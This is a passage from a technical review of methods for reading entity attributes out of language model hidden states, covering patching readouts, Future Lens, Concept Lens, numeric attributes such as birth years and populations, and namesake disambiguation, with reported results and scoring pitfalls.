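Such errors become more likely when a success at any target layer counts. Suppose 2% of irrelevant texts contain the value. With 28 target layers and independent outputs, the chance of at least one false hit would be $1 - 0.98^{28}$, or about 43%. Outputs from neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be many times 2%.

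The rule also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the listed one. "NYC" doesn't match "New York City", and neither does "New York". Hernandez and colleagues note that their dataset, which the patching experiment used, lists one answer per entity even for attributes that can have several correct values, such as the outside colour of a fruit. A readout that returns "green" for an apple would count as a miss if the dataset lists "red". Such misses are less common in the experiment because its filter kept only facts for which the model had already produced the listed wording.

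Stricter scoring takes little extra work. In a comparison of generated phrases, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* counts an answer as correct only if the concept appears as a complete word or phrase, and counts exact matches separately. Checking a random sample of hits and misses by hand would show how often an automatic rule is wrong for a given attribute.

If the candidate values are known, a researcher can also compare their probabilities instead of generating text. For example, the researcher can use the formula above to compute the probability of "New York City" token by token in the patched run, and compare it with that of "New Delhi". This avoids counting incidental mentions, but longer values still tend to get lower probabilities, and paraphrases count only if they are on the list.

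### Reading the next few tokens from one state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to extract several tokens from one hidden state. It tested whether the state at "in", in "Madison Square Garden is located in", already determines "York" as well as "New". All the experiments used GPT-J, with text from the Pile. The 1,000 test positions were all places where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

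They compared three approaches:

- Linear maps, trained on 100,000 positions, predict a later token directly from the state. There is a separate map for each layer and each distance ahead.
- Fixed prompts need no training. They amount to a patching readout with a generic target prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about".
- Learned prompts work the same way but replace the words with ten vectors, trained separately for each layer on 10,000 positions so that the continuation matches the original one.

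The learned prompt did best, correctly predicting the token after next more than 48% of the time in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a simple table of which token usually follows which. Its accuracy for this token peaked at layer 14 of 28, whereas the next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

Without training, the method did much worse. Pal and colleagues report results at layer 14 separately for short and long input tokens. Weighting these by how common each group was gives about 20% for the fixed prompt and 49% for the learned one, so at that layer the training-free version was no better than the table of token pairs. A fixed prompt written for a particular attribute might do better, since the prompts tested here didn't tell the model what to look for.

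The test behind the 48% figure was also easier than it sounds. When Pal and colleagues tested the prompts on "York", they had already added the correct "New" to the text. The linear maps had to predict "York" from the state alone, so part of the prompts' advantage may come from seeing the previous token. Each figure also measures accuracy on one token at a time. For named entities, the learned prompt got 44%, 42% and 37% of the second, third and fourth tokens right, so it recovered all three for at most 37% of the names.

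Accuracy also depended on the form of the input token. The learned prompt was right 52% of the time when the state came from a lower-case token with a leading space, and 33% when it came from one without a leading space, which is often the end of a split word. (The results for capitals are based on only about 20 examples each.) The model's confidence helps identify reliable readings. Predictions for the token after next were correct 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%, compared with 26% when it was below 30%.

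Like the tuned lens, Future Lens predicts how the text continues, which is a drawback for reading attributes. In the paper's example, "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" gives "Back to the Future" in the late layers, because a title should come next. At "Fly", the last token of the name, most middle layers give "movie Marty McFly" instead. The film is clearly associated with the name, but its title isn't what comes next at that point.

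### Concept Lens: scoring a whole phrase

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends the J-lens to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. Its standard example describes an object whose gravity traps light and asks for the boundary around it. The model has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, which could equally be the start of "black coffee". Concept Lens proceeds as follows:

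1. It takes tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens.
2. For each one, it shows the model the original text and lets it complete a concept starting with that token. "Black" might become "black hole".
3. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris". It averages the hidden states in that last sentence, after subtracting what is typical of each position. Since only the candidate changes, the remaining vector $v_C$ should represent the candidate as a whole.
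4. If the vector comes from a different layer than the state under study, it finds a vector at the state's layer whose J-lens effect is as similar as possible.
5. It ranks the candidates together with all single vocabulary tokens, according to how closely their directions match that of the state $h$ after both pass through the lens:

$$\text{score}(C) \propto \cos\big(\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

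In the test with split words, vectors built this way found the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, far more often than the averaged fragments did. The method apparently preserves a word's identity when the model can join the pieces.

The main test used 2,400 prompts like the black hole example and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the oldest from 2024. A readout counted as a success if the unspoken concept ranked in the top ten in at least one layer within a range fixed beforehand. The average success rate was 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, the modified version that works better in early layers. A random ranking would have succeeded in less than 0.1% of cases, so having many layers to choose from explains almost none of these successes.

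The model sees the original text in step 2, so it can guess the concept from the description without using the hidden state. To measure this, the models proposed candidates from the text alone, without a first token from the lens. In a further condition, the correct concept was added to the candidates so that only the scoring could fail. The table shows the success rates with the R-lens, in percent.

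| Model | First tokens from the lens | Text alone | Correct concept added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 41.3 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6 | 40.6 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.7 | 46.2 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3 | 52.8 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.8 | 55.3 | 81.8 |

The Concept Lens helped in four models and hurt in Qwen3.6-27B. Most failures occurred because the right concept never became a candidate, so a failed reading is weak evidence that the state lacks the concept.

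A separate test shows that the scoring does depend on the state. Replacing the state with one from a paired prompt about a different concept, while keeping the candidates fixed, reduced how often the correct concept ranked among the top ten candidates from 61%–88% of cases to 1%–11%. The test covers only pairs where the method had already proposed both concepts, between 98 and 204 of the 1,200 pairs.

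Concept Lens has a less clear advantage over ranking candidates by how likely they are to continue the text. When both methods ranked the same candidates in Llama-3.1-8B, Concept Lens put the right one in the top ten in 98% of cases, compared with 71% for likelihood. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 90% and 88%. That two-point gap is little evidence of an advantage, because Concept Lens could use the best of 42 layers there, while likelihood had only one score.

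The test most relevant to New York City and New Delhi used 37 pairs of concepts that share their first token. A pair counted as a pass only if Concept Lens ranked the correct concept above the other for both prompts. Depending on the model, 19 to 26 pairs passed, whereas the first token alone can't separate any of them. That leaves 30% to 49% of the pairs unresolved.

With the J-lens, replacing one concept's vector with a second concept's inside the running model moved the second concept's answer into the top ten in 28% to 60% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. The vectors therefore have some of the effect on the model that their labels suggest.

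The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the success rate. On the subset of prompts that could be reworded as direct questions or instructions, the J-lens version succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases in Qwen3-14B, compared with 31.5% for the original wording on the full set. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still reached 31% to 56%. The paper suggests that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. If so, the low rate is not entirely due to the readout.

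The benchmark also differs from attribute extraction because its targets are concepts implied by a description, such as "black hole", rather than attributes of a named entity. Concept Lens has not yet been tested on reading "New York City" from the state at "States".

### Which methods need training?

The simplest readouts need no preparation but do not solve the problems of collisions and string matching. More elaborate ones need from a few minutes of calibration to separately trained models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes two earlier extensions of the J-lens, which are included in the table. Template Lens compares a state with stored vectors for a fixed list of phrases, and Oracle Lens uses trained models to write phrases and convert them back into vectors.

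| Method | Preparation |
|---|---|
| First token in a vocabulary projection | None |
| Patching with string matching | None |
| Linear map for each attribute | Eight example facts per attribute, plus a search for the best settings |
| Future Lens, fixed prompt | None |
| Future Lens, learned prompt | Training ten vectors per layer on 10,000 text positions |
| Concept Lens | A fitted J-lens or R-lens, and calibration on 300 single-token words |
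| Template Lens | A fitted lens, and 200 sentence beginnings for each phrase on the list |
| Oracle Lens | Training separate models for each layer |

For Qwen3.6-27B, calibrating Concept Lens takes at most 0.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and each prompt then takes about four seconds. Template Lens takes 20 to 30 hours, and its generated text costs another $1,500 to $2,000. Even a list of 38,400 phrases contained only 25.7% of the concepts in the benchmark. Oracle Lens takes an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 processor-hours for a single layer.

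These figures for Concept Lens and Template Lens don't include fitting the underlying lens, but researchers can sometimes download one that is already fitted. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides fitted J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models and a Template Lens for Qwen3.6-27B.

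## Why are numeric attributes hard to read?

Llama 2 correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, but its vocabulary has no token for that year. The year is split into several tokens, as "New York City" is, but the pieces of a number are worse clues than the pieces of a name. "York" appears in the names of a handful of places, while "9" can be part of almost any kind of quantity. Numbers also raise a problem that names don't, because a model may represent a quantity as a position on a scale, and no token stands for a position.

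### How tokenizers split a year and a population

Language models commonly tokenize numbers in one of two ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, which uses the second scheme, splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so any leftover group of one or two digits comes last.

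The table applies both schemes to Popper's birth year and to 3,665,958, the population of the Indian state of Tripura in an April 2022 copy of Wikidata.

| Number | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 1 · 9 · 0 · 2 | 190 · 2 |
| 3665958 | 3 · 6 · 6 · 5 · 9 · 5 · 8 | 366 · 595 · 8 |
| 3,665,958 | 3 · , · 6 · 6 · 5 · , · 9 · 5 · 8 | 3 · , · 665 · , · 958 |

Even a projection that always ranked the number's first token at the top would not recover the whole number. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the projection would return "1" for Popper and for everyone else born between 1000 and 1999. With three-digit tokens it would return "190", which narrows the year to a decade. For the population, "366" gives the leading digits but not the order of magnitude, because 366, 36,612 and 366 million can all begin with that token. Lower-ranked tokens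 don't reliably supply the remaining digits, because a "2" further down the list could be the last digit of 1902 or the first digit of something else.

In some models, the first token of a number carries no information about the number's value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists token counts for numbers in five model families. Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit, but Mistral and Phi put a leading-space token first, so 9 takes two tokens and 100 takes four. For Mistral and Phi, a script that compares only first tokens would count any two numbers as a match.

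Commas also change the split, because they group digits in threes from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that adding commas raised accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8% in GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% in GPT-4. They tested arithmetic in models from March 2023, so the result is weak evidence about recall, but it shows that a model can treat two spellings of one number quite differently. A readout that searches for "366" will miss a population that the model would write with commas, because the first token would be "3".

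### A position on a scale has no token

Suppose that the state at the end of a name contains some amount $t$ of a fixed direction $u$, and that $t$ grows with the person's birth year:

$$h = h_0 + t\,u, \qquad w_k \cdot h = w_k \cdot h_0 + t\,(w_k \cdot u)$$

The second equation gives the projection score of token $k$, whose row in the unembedding matrix is $w_k$. As $t$ changes, each token's score moves along a straight line. (In Llama models, the rescaling step multiplies all scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which token wins.)

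Scores that are linear in birth year can still separate decades. Let $t$ run from 0 for people born around 1900 to 9 for those born around 1990, and let the token for decade $k$ have the score $kt - k^2/2$. At $t = 5$, "195" scores 12.5, while "194" and "196" each score 12. But this requires the rows for "190" to "199" to have exactly the right alignment with $u$. Training does little to produce this alignment at the end of a name, where the next token is rarely a year.

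Even with the best arrangement, vocabulary projection cannot recover the last digit of a year. Each digit's score is a straight line as a function of the year's position, and a line can be the highest of several only over one unbroken range. The digit "2" would have to score highest for 1902, not for 1903, and highest again for 1912. Turning a position into digits takes a nonlinear computation, which the layers above the state can perform but vocabulary projection leaves out.

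### Directions for birth years and populations

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found directions of this kind in four models from 2023. For each of six properties, they took 1,000 well-known entities from Wikidata, asked the model for the value, and saved the state at the last token of the name, at 30% of the model's depth (about layer 12 of 40 in Llama 2 13B). They applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions in which the states vary with the model's answers. They included the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

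The table gives the best R² for each property, which is the share of the variation in the answers that the directions account for.

| Property | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
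| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

In Llama 2 13B, the best fit for birth years used seven directions, and two were enough for a fit 80% as good. Shuffled answers and random vectors gave no comparable fit.

An R² of 0.91 still leaves a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation of the answers. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the predictions would typically be off by about 30 years. The standard deviation was probably large, since the sample includes a painter listed as born in 1590. These directions place a person in roughly the right era, but they are not evidence that the state contains the exact year.

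To find out whether the model uses the directions, Heinzerling and Inui pushed the states of 100 other entities along them, in 80 steps of varying strength, and recorded the model's answers. When they pushed Popper's states along one of the birth-year directions, Llama 2 13B's answer for his birth year changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and 1880. They measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a stronger push always goes with a higher answer. In Llama 2 13B it was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

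Each push changed five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name. That is a much larger intervention than patching a single state, so these correlations don't predict how well a patching readout would do.

The answers change in jumps. For Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, the unedited model gave a population of 40,000. The smallest push upwards produced 10 million, and stronger ones produced 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, with long plateaus in between. Heinzerling and Inui suspect this is partly due to tokenization and to how often the model has seen certain figures, such as the populations of China and the world. If so, the later layers tend to turn a position into the nearest familiar number, and a patching readout could return a round figure even when the state holds a more precise one.

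Some of these directions are not specific to one property. In Llama 2 7B, pushes along a direction had an average correlation of 0.65 with the target property and 0.53 with other properties. The correlations were further apart in the 13B model, at 0.85 and 0.58, though the 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low figures for population and longitude in the same model, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. Part of the overlap reflects real relationships between properties, since people born later usually die later. The rest suggests that a state may hold something like "a large number", which becomes a year or a height only when the prompt asks for one, and plain projection involves no such prompt.

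### How does a model space its numbers?

A direction can keep numbers in order without spacing them evenly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) gave six models prompts that repeat numbers, in the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", and took the state at the last equals sign. The numbers clustered around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The paper reduced the states to one dimension and measured how the gap between neighbouring clusters changes as the numbers grow. The spacing is linear if each gap is ten times the previous one, and logarithmic if all the gaps are equal.

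Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation without using the numbers' values. Along that direction, each gap was between 0.54 and 1.33 times the previous one, which is close to logarithmic spacing or even more compressed. In Llama 2 7B, the factor was 0.83 at layer 3, and the numbers were in almost perfect order (rank correlation 0.97). In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was only 0.41, so the spacing there means little.

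Partial least squares gave very different factors for the same models, such as 2.62 for Llama 2 7B and 14.87 for Mistral 7B. AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that this method distorts the spacing because it fits the states to the numbers themselves. Their criticism also applies to Heinzerling and Inui's directions, though it weakens the evidence about spacing more than the evidence about order.

Part of the number line may reflect how many digits a number has. As a control, the study used random letter strings, which have no size except their number of letters. In Pythia and Mistral, these also lined up in order of length, with a correlation of 0.89. The main direction explained about half as much of the variation for letters as for numbers, so magnitude probably adds something, but clusters of numbers around powers of ten are easy to sort by counting digits. The study also cites work suggesting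 that models represent numbers digit by digit, in base 10, which would leave even less of a single scale to read magnitude from.

A second experiment used birth years and populations, with about 1,000 entities. It kept only questions that the model answered correctly and read the state at the question mark. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with the true value was 0.84 for birth years (at layer 29 of 32) and 0.63 for populations (at layer 9). AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the weaker result to populations that change and to approximate figures in the training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 3.2 1B the correlation was 0.62 for populations and 0.03 for birth years. The 0.84 is also weak evidence about the state at the name, because three layers before the output, the state at the question mark also reflects the answer the model is about to give.

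### A direction that predicts the year but doesn't control it

A regression can extract a number from a state in a different way than the model does. Heinzerling and Inui's elevation results hint at this gap, since the directions predicted elevation poorly but worked well for editing. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows the opposite for birth years in Llama 2 7B.

They used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" about people born in the twentieth century, and took the state at the last name token, at layer 8. The next token is a single digit, so they computed the expected decade by averaging the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, the expected decade should move to the second person's.

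The direction came from three methods: ordinary regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), and training directly on the effect of the swap. Mean squared errors are hard to picture, so the table gives typical errors instead.

| Direction | Variation in birth year left unexplained | Typical error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge regression | 25% | 2.7 decades |
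| Trained on the swap | 69% | 2.5 decades |
| No swap | | 3.7 decades |

Of the three directions compared, the one from ordinary regression predicted birth years best, but swapping along it did not change the model's answer. Some of its apparent accuracy was overfitting, though it still explained 62% of the variation for new people. The direction with the strongest effect on the answer predicted birth years worst.

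The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Emneby and colleagues break the states down into uncorrelated directions and show that the weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the birth year}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and $n$ the number of examples. Take a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and a second one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, the first gets a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10. With the penalty that worked best here, which makes $\lambda/n$ equal to 1.25, the weights become 0.19 and 0.0008. Ordinary regression therefore puts most of its weight on directions in which the states hardly differ.

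Researchers sometimes check a patching readout against a trained probe. If the probe finds the birth year and patching doesn't, the probe may rely on a pattern that the model's later layers don't use. Patching copies the whole state, including whichever directions the model does use, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. Patching can still fail if the later layers don't convert the state into a year in the new prompt.

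Even the best direction left a typical error of 25 years, so a single direction carries only part of what the model uses. The experiment covers one model from 2023. In the paper's second test, on a very small transformer trained on an artificial task, a direction also predicted well but had no effect, and there it predicted well on new data too.

### Few direct tests exist

None of these experiments applies vocabulary projection or a patching readout to a numeric attribute of a named entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report results for 19 attributes in GPT-J, none of them numeric, although the dataset they started from includes two attributes with years as values. The retest on Llama 3.1 and Ministral used six of the same 19 attributes, so it didn't cover numeric attributes either.

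The closest evidence from a patching readout is a single example. When Vicuna 13B described Diana from her layer 6 state, it correctly gave her years of birth and death, 1961 and 1997. The later layers can evidently retrieve dates for someone this famous, but one example is not enough to estimate a success rate.

Hernandez and colleagues tested their linear maps on years. In GPT-J, the map's first token matched the model's for 54% of US presidents' birth years and 52% of their election years. Each map is built from eight of the dataset's 19 presidents, which leaves only 11 for testing. The 15 distinct birth years have only nine different first tokens in GPT-J, so a match doesn't always identify the year. For election years, the selected layer was the input embedding, so the map used the last token of the president's name before the model had processed the name. The paper lists numerical attributes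 among the types it has not explored.

Projection has worked on years in a different setting. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies prompts where GPT-2 must complete a year with two digits that make it later than a year given earlier. It projects the outputs of the model's components onto those two-digit tokens. As a check, it also measures the components' direct effect on the model's scores, and the two sets of results differ only in magnitude. So number tokens alone don't make projection fail. But in that setting the model was about to write a year and the prompt supplied the information, and neither is true at the end of an entity's name.

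A direct test on birth years would be easy to run. With a single-digit tokenizer, the target prompt could be "x was born in 19", and the researcher would compare the ten digit tokens in the patched run. With three-digit tokens, the prompt should stop before the year, and the candidates are "190" to "199". The placeholder comes early in both prompts, so the target layer should be low to limit contamination, especially if the model writes out the whole year one digit at a time.

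### Scoring a number

Exact-match scoring treats 1903 and 1619 as equally wrong when the correct answer is 1902. Counting correct digits is no better, because 1899 and 1900 share only one digit but are a year apart, while 1602 and 1902 share three and are 300 years apart.

For years, the absolute difference is a sensible error. For populations, a ratio works better, for example

$$\text{error} = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\text{readout}}{\text{reference}}\right|$$

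If the reference value is 40,000, a readout of 25,000 has a log10 error of 0.2, and a readout of 10 million has an error of 2.4. The compressed spacing that AlQuabeh and colleagues describe is another reason to measure error by ratios, because with such spacing a small shift in the state would change a large number by much more than a small one. Either error should be compared with that of a constant guess, because a readout that always returns a typical value can look accurate.

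Correlations alone can hide enormous errors. The pushes on Zittau had a rank correlation of 0.98, but they ended with the town's population at 7.5 billion.

Searching the generated text for the value produces false hits when the number is short. Heinzerling and Inui's data lists the elevation of the German town of Demmin as 8 metres, and a search for "8" would find it in "1988". The search also misses rounded answers. "3.7 million" is within 1% of Tripura's population, but only its first digit matches the full figure. It is safer to extract the number together with words such as "million", convert it, and set a tolerance before looking at the outputs.

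Scoring also has to account for units. The Italian town of Sondrio lies at 360 metres, so the answer "1,181 feet" is correct. Heinzerling and Inui removed reference values in non-standard units, but a model trained on American text may still answer in feet. Longitudes wrap around, so 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, not 358.

Finally, some attributes have no single correct value. Wikidata often lists several populations for a city, from different years or conflicting sources, and Heinzerling and Inui took the most frequent one as the reference. Their data also includes a death year of 2263 for Spock from *Star Trek*, so the reference values are worth a quick check. The model's own answer to the same prompt, with the name written out, is a better reference than Wikidata for judging a readout. If the model gives a city's population as 500,000, a readout of 500,000 is correct, even if the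 city has since grown to 600,000. Asking the question in several wordings shows how much the model's answers vary, and a readout from a patched state is unlikely to be more precise than those answers.

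## What happens when several entities share a name?

At the last token of "Michael Jordan", the R-lens returns "basketball" within a few layers. This is correct for the athlete, but another Michael Jordan is a computer scientist and statistician at Berkeley. If a text opens with "Michael Jordan" and turns out to be about the statistician, a lens that returns "basketball" at the name will give an attribute of the wrong man, even though the lens is working correctly.

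### Cues before and after the name

| Position of the cue | Example | What the state at "Jordan" can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the name | "The statistics seminar was led by Michael Jordan" | The cue and the name |
| After the name | "Michael Jordan led the statistics seminar" | The name only |
| No cue | "Michael Jordan arrived late" | The name only |

The last two sentences begin with the same tokens, and attention cannot reach later tokens, so at every layer the model computes the same vector at "Jordan" in both. The same is true of a sentence about the athlete that opens with his name. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) calls the states of such a shared beginning identical "by construction". Whatever the layer, lens or target prompt, this state cannot reveal which man the rest of the sentence describes. At best, the readout returns what the model associates with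 the bare name.

The model may store facts about both men and resolve which one is meant at a later word, but a readout taken at the name misses this. An answer about the athlete is then neither a readout failure nor a knowledge gap.

Pairs in which the distinguishing cue comes after the ambiguous word can slip into an experiment. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of words such as "bank" and "mouse" in two contexts. One pair that passed the paper's checks for all three models is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The text up to "pen" is identical in both, so the states at "pen" are the same and the distance between them is zero. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" also comes after "bank", so it can't explain any difference between the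 state at "bank" there and the one in "I need to go to the bank".

Many of their other pairs put the cue before the ambiguous word, as in "my wireless mouse". Averaged over all pairs, the two states differed most in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-32B (2024), the median cosine distance was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late ones. But the next-token probabilities computed from the two projections differed most in the last layers. A late projection mostly predicts the next token, and different words follow "bank" in the two sentences whatever its sense, so this result doesn't make late layers the best place to look for a word's sense.

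### Do hidden states separate namesakes?

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested five models, the newest from 2024, on text that makes clear which entity a name refers to. They distinguish two difficulties. A name is *ambiguous* if it can refer to several entities, and an entity has high *variability* if its names look very different from each other.

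They measure ambiguity by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a name's occurrences that refer to entity $i$. In their data, "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, to the university 13 times, and to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each. That gives 1.72 bits. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, which gives 0.32 bits. For variability, they count the character edits that turn one of an entity's names into another, divide by the length of the longer name, and average over all pairs of names. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", two names for the same team, differ a great deal by this measure.

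Each sentence was repeated and the name was read in the second copy, so that the model's hidden state at the name could reflect the whole sentence, including cues that come after the name. The idea comes from *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, which compared sentences with the same beginning and different endings. States taken only from the beginning of the second copy still reflected how the sentence ended.

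Sakata and colleagues then scored the states in four steps:

1. Reduce each state to 20 numbers with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities.
2. Average the states of each entity to get its centre.
3. Assign every state to the nearest centre. The states assigned to one centre form a cluster.
4. Compute the cluster's *purity*, the share of its states that belong to its most common entity, and its *inverse purity*, the share of the entity's states that ended up in its own cluster. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

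Suppose each Jordan has ten states, and the athlete's cluster contains nine of his states and three of the statistician's. Its purity is 75% (9/12), its inverse purity is 90% (9/10), and its F1 score is 0.82.

The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against ambiguity or variability. Higher is better, but the area is not the share of names a model resolves, and 0.5 is not chance level.

| Model | Ambiguity, layer 0 | Ambiguity, layer 1 | Ambiguity, best layer | Variability, layer 1 | Variability, best layer | Variability, last layer |
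|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.80 (12) | 0.57 | 0.66 (6) | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 (32) | 0.47 | 0.82 (7) | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.89 (10) | 0.51 | 0.84 (6) | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.88 (8) | 0.74 | 0.83 (5) | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.89 (13) | 0.69 | 0.83 (4) | 0.66 |

At layer 0, the state at "Jordan" is just the token's input vector, so it is the same for both men. Most of the separation appears after one layer, and the score then changes little. The states for different names of one entity become similar more slowly, then grow less similar again in the late layers. Sakata and colleagues tentatively attribute this late change to next-word prediction.

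The models' lead on ambiguous names is smaller than it appears in the table. Random vectors, drawn afresh for every occurrence, scored 0.67, probably because an ambiguous name has only a few candidate entities and each vector shifts its own entity's centre towards itself. The models' score of about 0.88 is therefore better compared with 0.67 than with 0.38.

It is also unclear whether the states identify each Jordan or only encode the topic of the sentence. After one layer, the state for "Jordan" can already contain information from "statistics" and "seminar", and the topic would distinguish the two men as well as their identities would. The study's baselines use the name but not the rest of the sentence, so they can't rule out that the states differ only by topic.

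*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) shows why a spelling-only control matters. It tests whether models recognise two spellings of a person's name, in the same script or in different ones, as the same person. A classifier trained on hidden states found the right answer even for pairs that the model got wrong, but a classifier that saw only the spellings did at least as well. The first classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model has knowledge it fails to use.

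There are also only 602 ambiguous names, and they are a mixed group. A city and its university are different kinds of thing, so the words around them differ. "Georgia", the country and the US state, is closer to the case of two people who share a name. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states for "Georgia" were mixed at layer 0 and formed separate groups by layer 8.

In the study's only patching readout, Llama 2 13B chose between two options for what "X" refers to. With states from early layers, it chose the right option about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong option was an entity with a similar state, such as San Francisco for San Diego, rather than a namesake. One of the ten worked examples in the prompt asks about Michael Jordan, but the alternative is Spain. Accuracy was only slightly higher for entities with better separated states (a correlation of 0.18), so good clustering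 is a weak guide to whether a patching readout will work.

A model's ordinary answers also change with the name used for an entity. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the founding year and headquarters of 40 organisations under each of their names. When an organisation's names were similar to each other, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers on average, compared with 39% when the names were dissimilar. Some of the conflicting years were close, such as 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross". A readout from one name should therefore be compared with the model's answer for that same name.

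### A mixed list or one fluent description

The closest evidence on unresolved names comes from common words. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) put each of 20 ambiguous words after two different cues. For "bank", the cues were "I am holding a fishing rod" and "I am trying to make a deposit". They patched the state at the word into layer 3 of the prompt "Tell me about X X X" and had the open model Gemma 2 9B continue the sentence "In this context, the word refers to". The table shows some of their examples.

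| Word and intended sense | Before layer 8 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bow (ribbon) | Bow and arrow | Decorative knot |
| Club (building) | Club Penguin, an online game; then a social club | Nightclub |
| Spring (source of water) | Spring Framework, a Java tool; then the season | Natural source of water |

Before the cue takes effect, the readout gives a single confident description of another sense, like the Smithsonian for "Will Smith". The layer 6 output for "spring" names the season but adds "not a natural water source", although the target prompt doesn't mention water. The state may already hold a trace of the cue, or the model may be contrasting two common meanings of the word. A search for "water source" would wrongly count this output as correct.

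A cue before the word doesn't guarantee the right sense. When unrelated sentences surrounded the cue, the right sense appeared later in the patched descriptions, and the model's own answers got worse. In one arrangement with three such sentences, Gemma answered both yes/no questions about the word correctly only half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it answered wrongly, the patched descriptions were also less likely to give the right sense. A wrong description can therefore accurately reflect how the model misread the word in the source run.

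These tests always supply a cue, so we have to infer from how the methods work what happens to a bare "Michael Jordan". Suppose the state is a weighted average of a state for the athlete (80%) and one for the statistician (20%). Projection scores then average with the same weights, apart from a common scaling factor. If "basketball" scores 10 for the athlete and 0 for the statistician, and "statistics" scores 0 and 10, the mixed state gives them 8 and 2. The list may contain words for both men, but "statistics" could easily rank below hundreds of other tokens and miss the top fifty.

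Even when both words appear, the list doesn't show whether they belong to two people or to one statistician who plays basketball. A mixed list doesn't prove that a name is shared either, since GPT-2's list for Sukarno included "Bangkok".

In a patching readout, once the model has written "American basketball", the rest of the text will usually stay with the athlete. If the model would start with the athlete 90% of the time and the statistician the other 10%, a readout that always picks the most probable token never mentions the statistician. The probability that he would appear at least once in 20 randomly sampled outputs is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Sampling also makes stray answers more likely, so it is useful to compare these outputs with the same number for an unrelated name.

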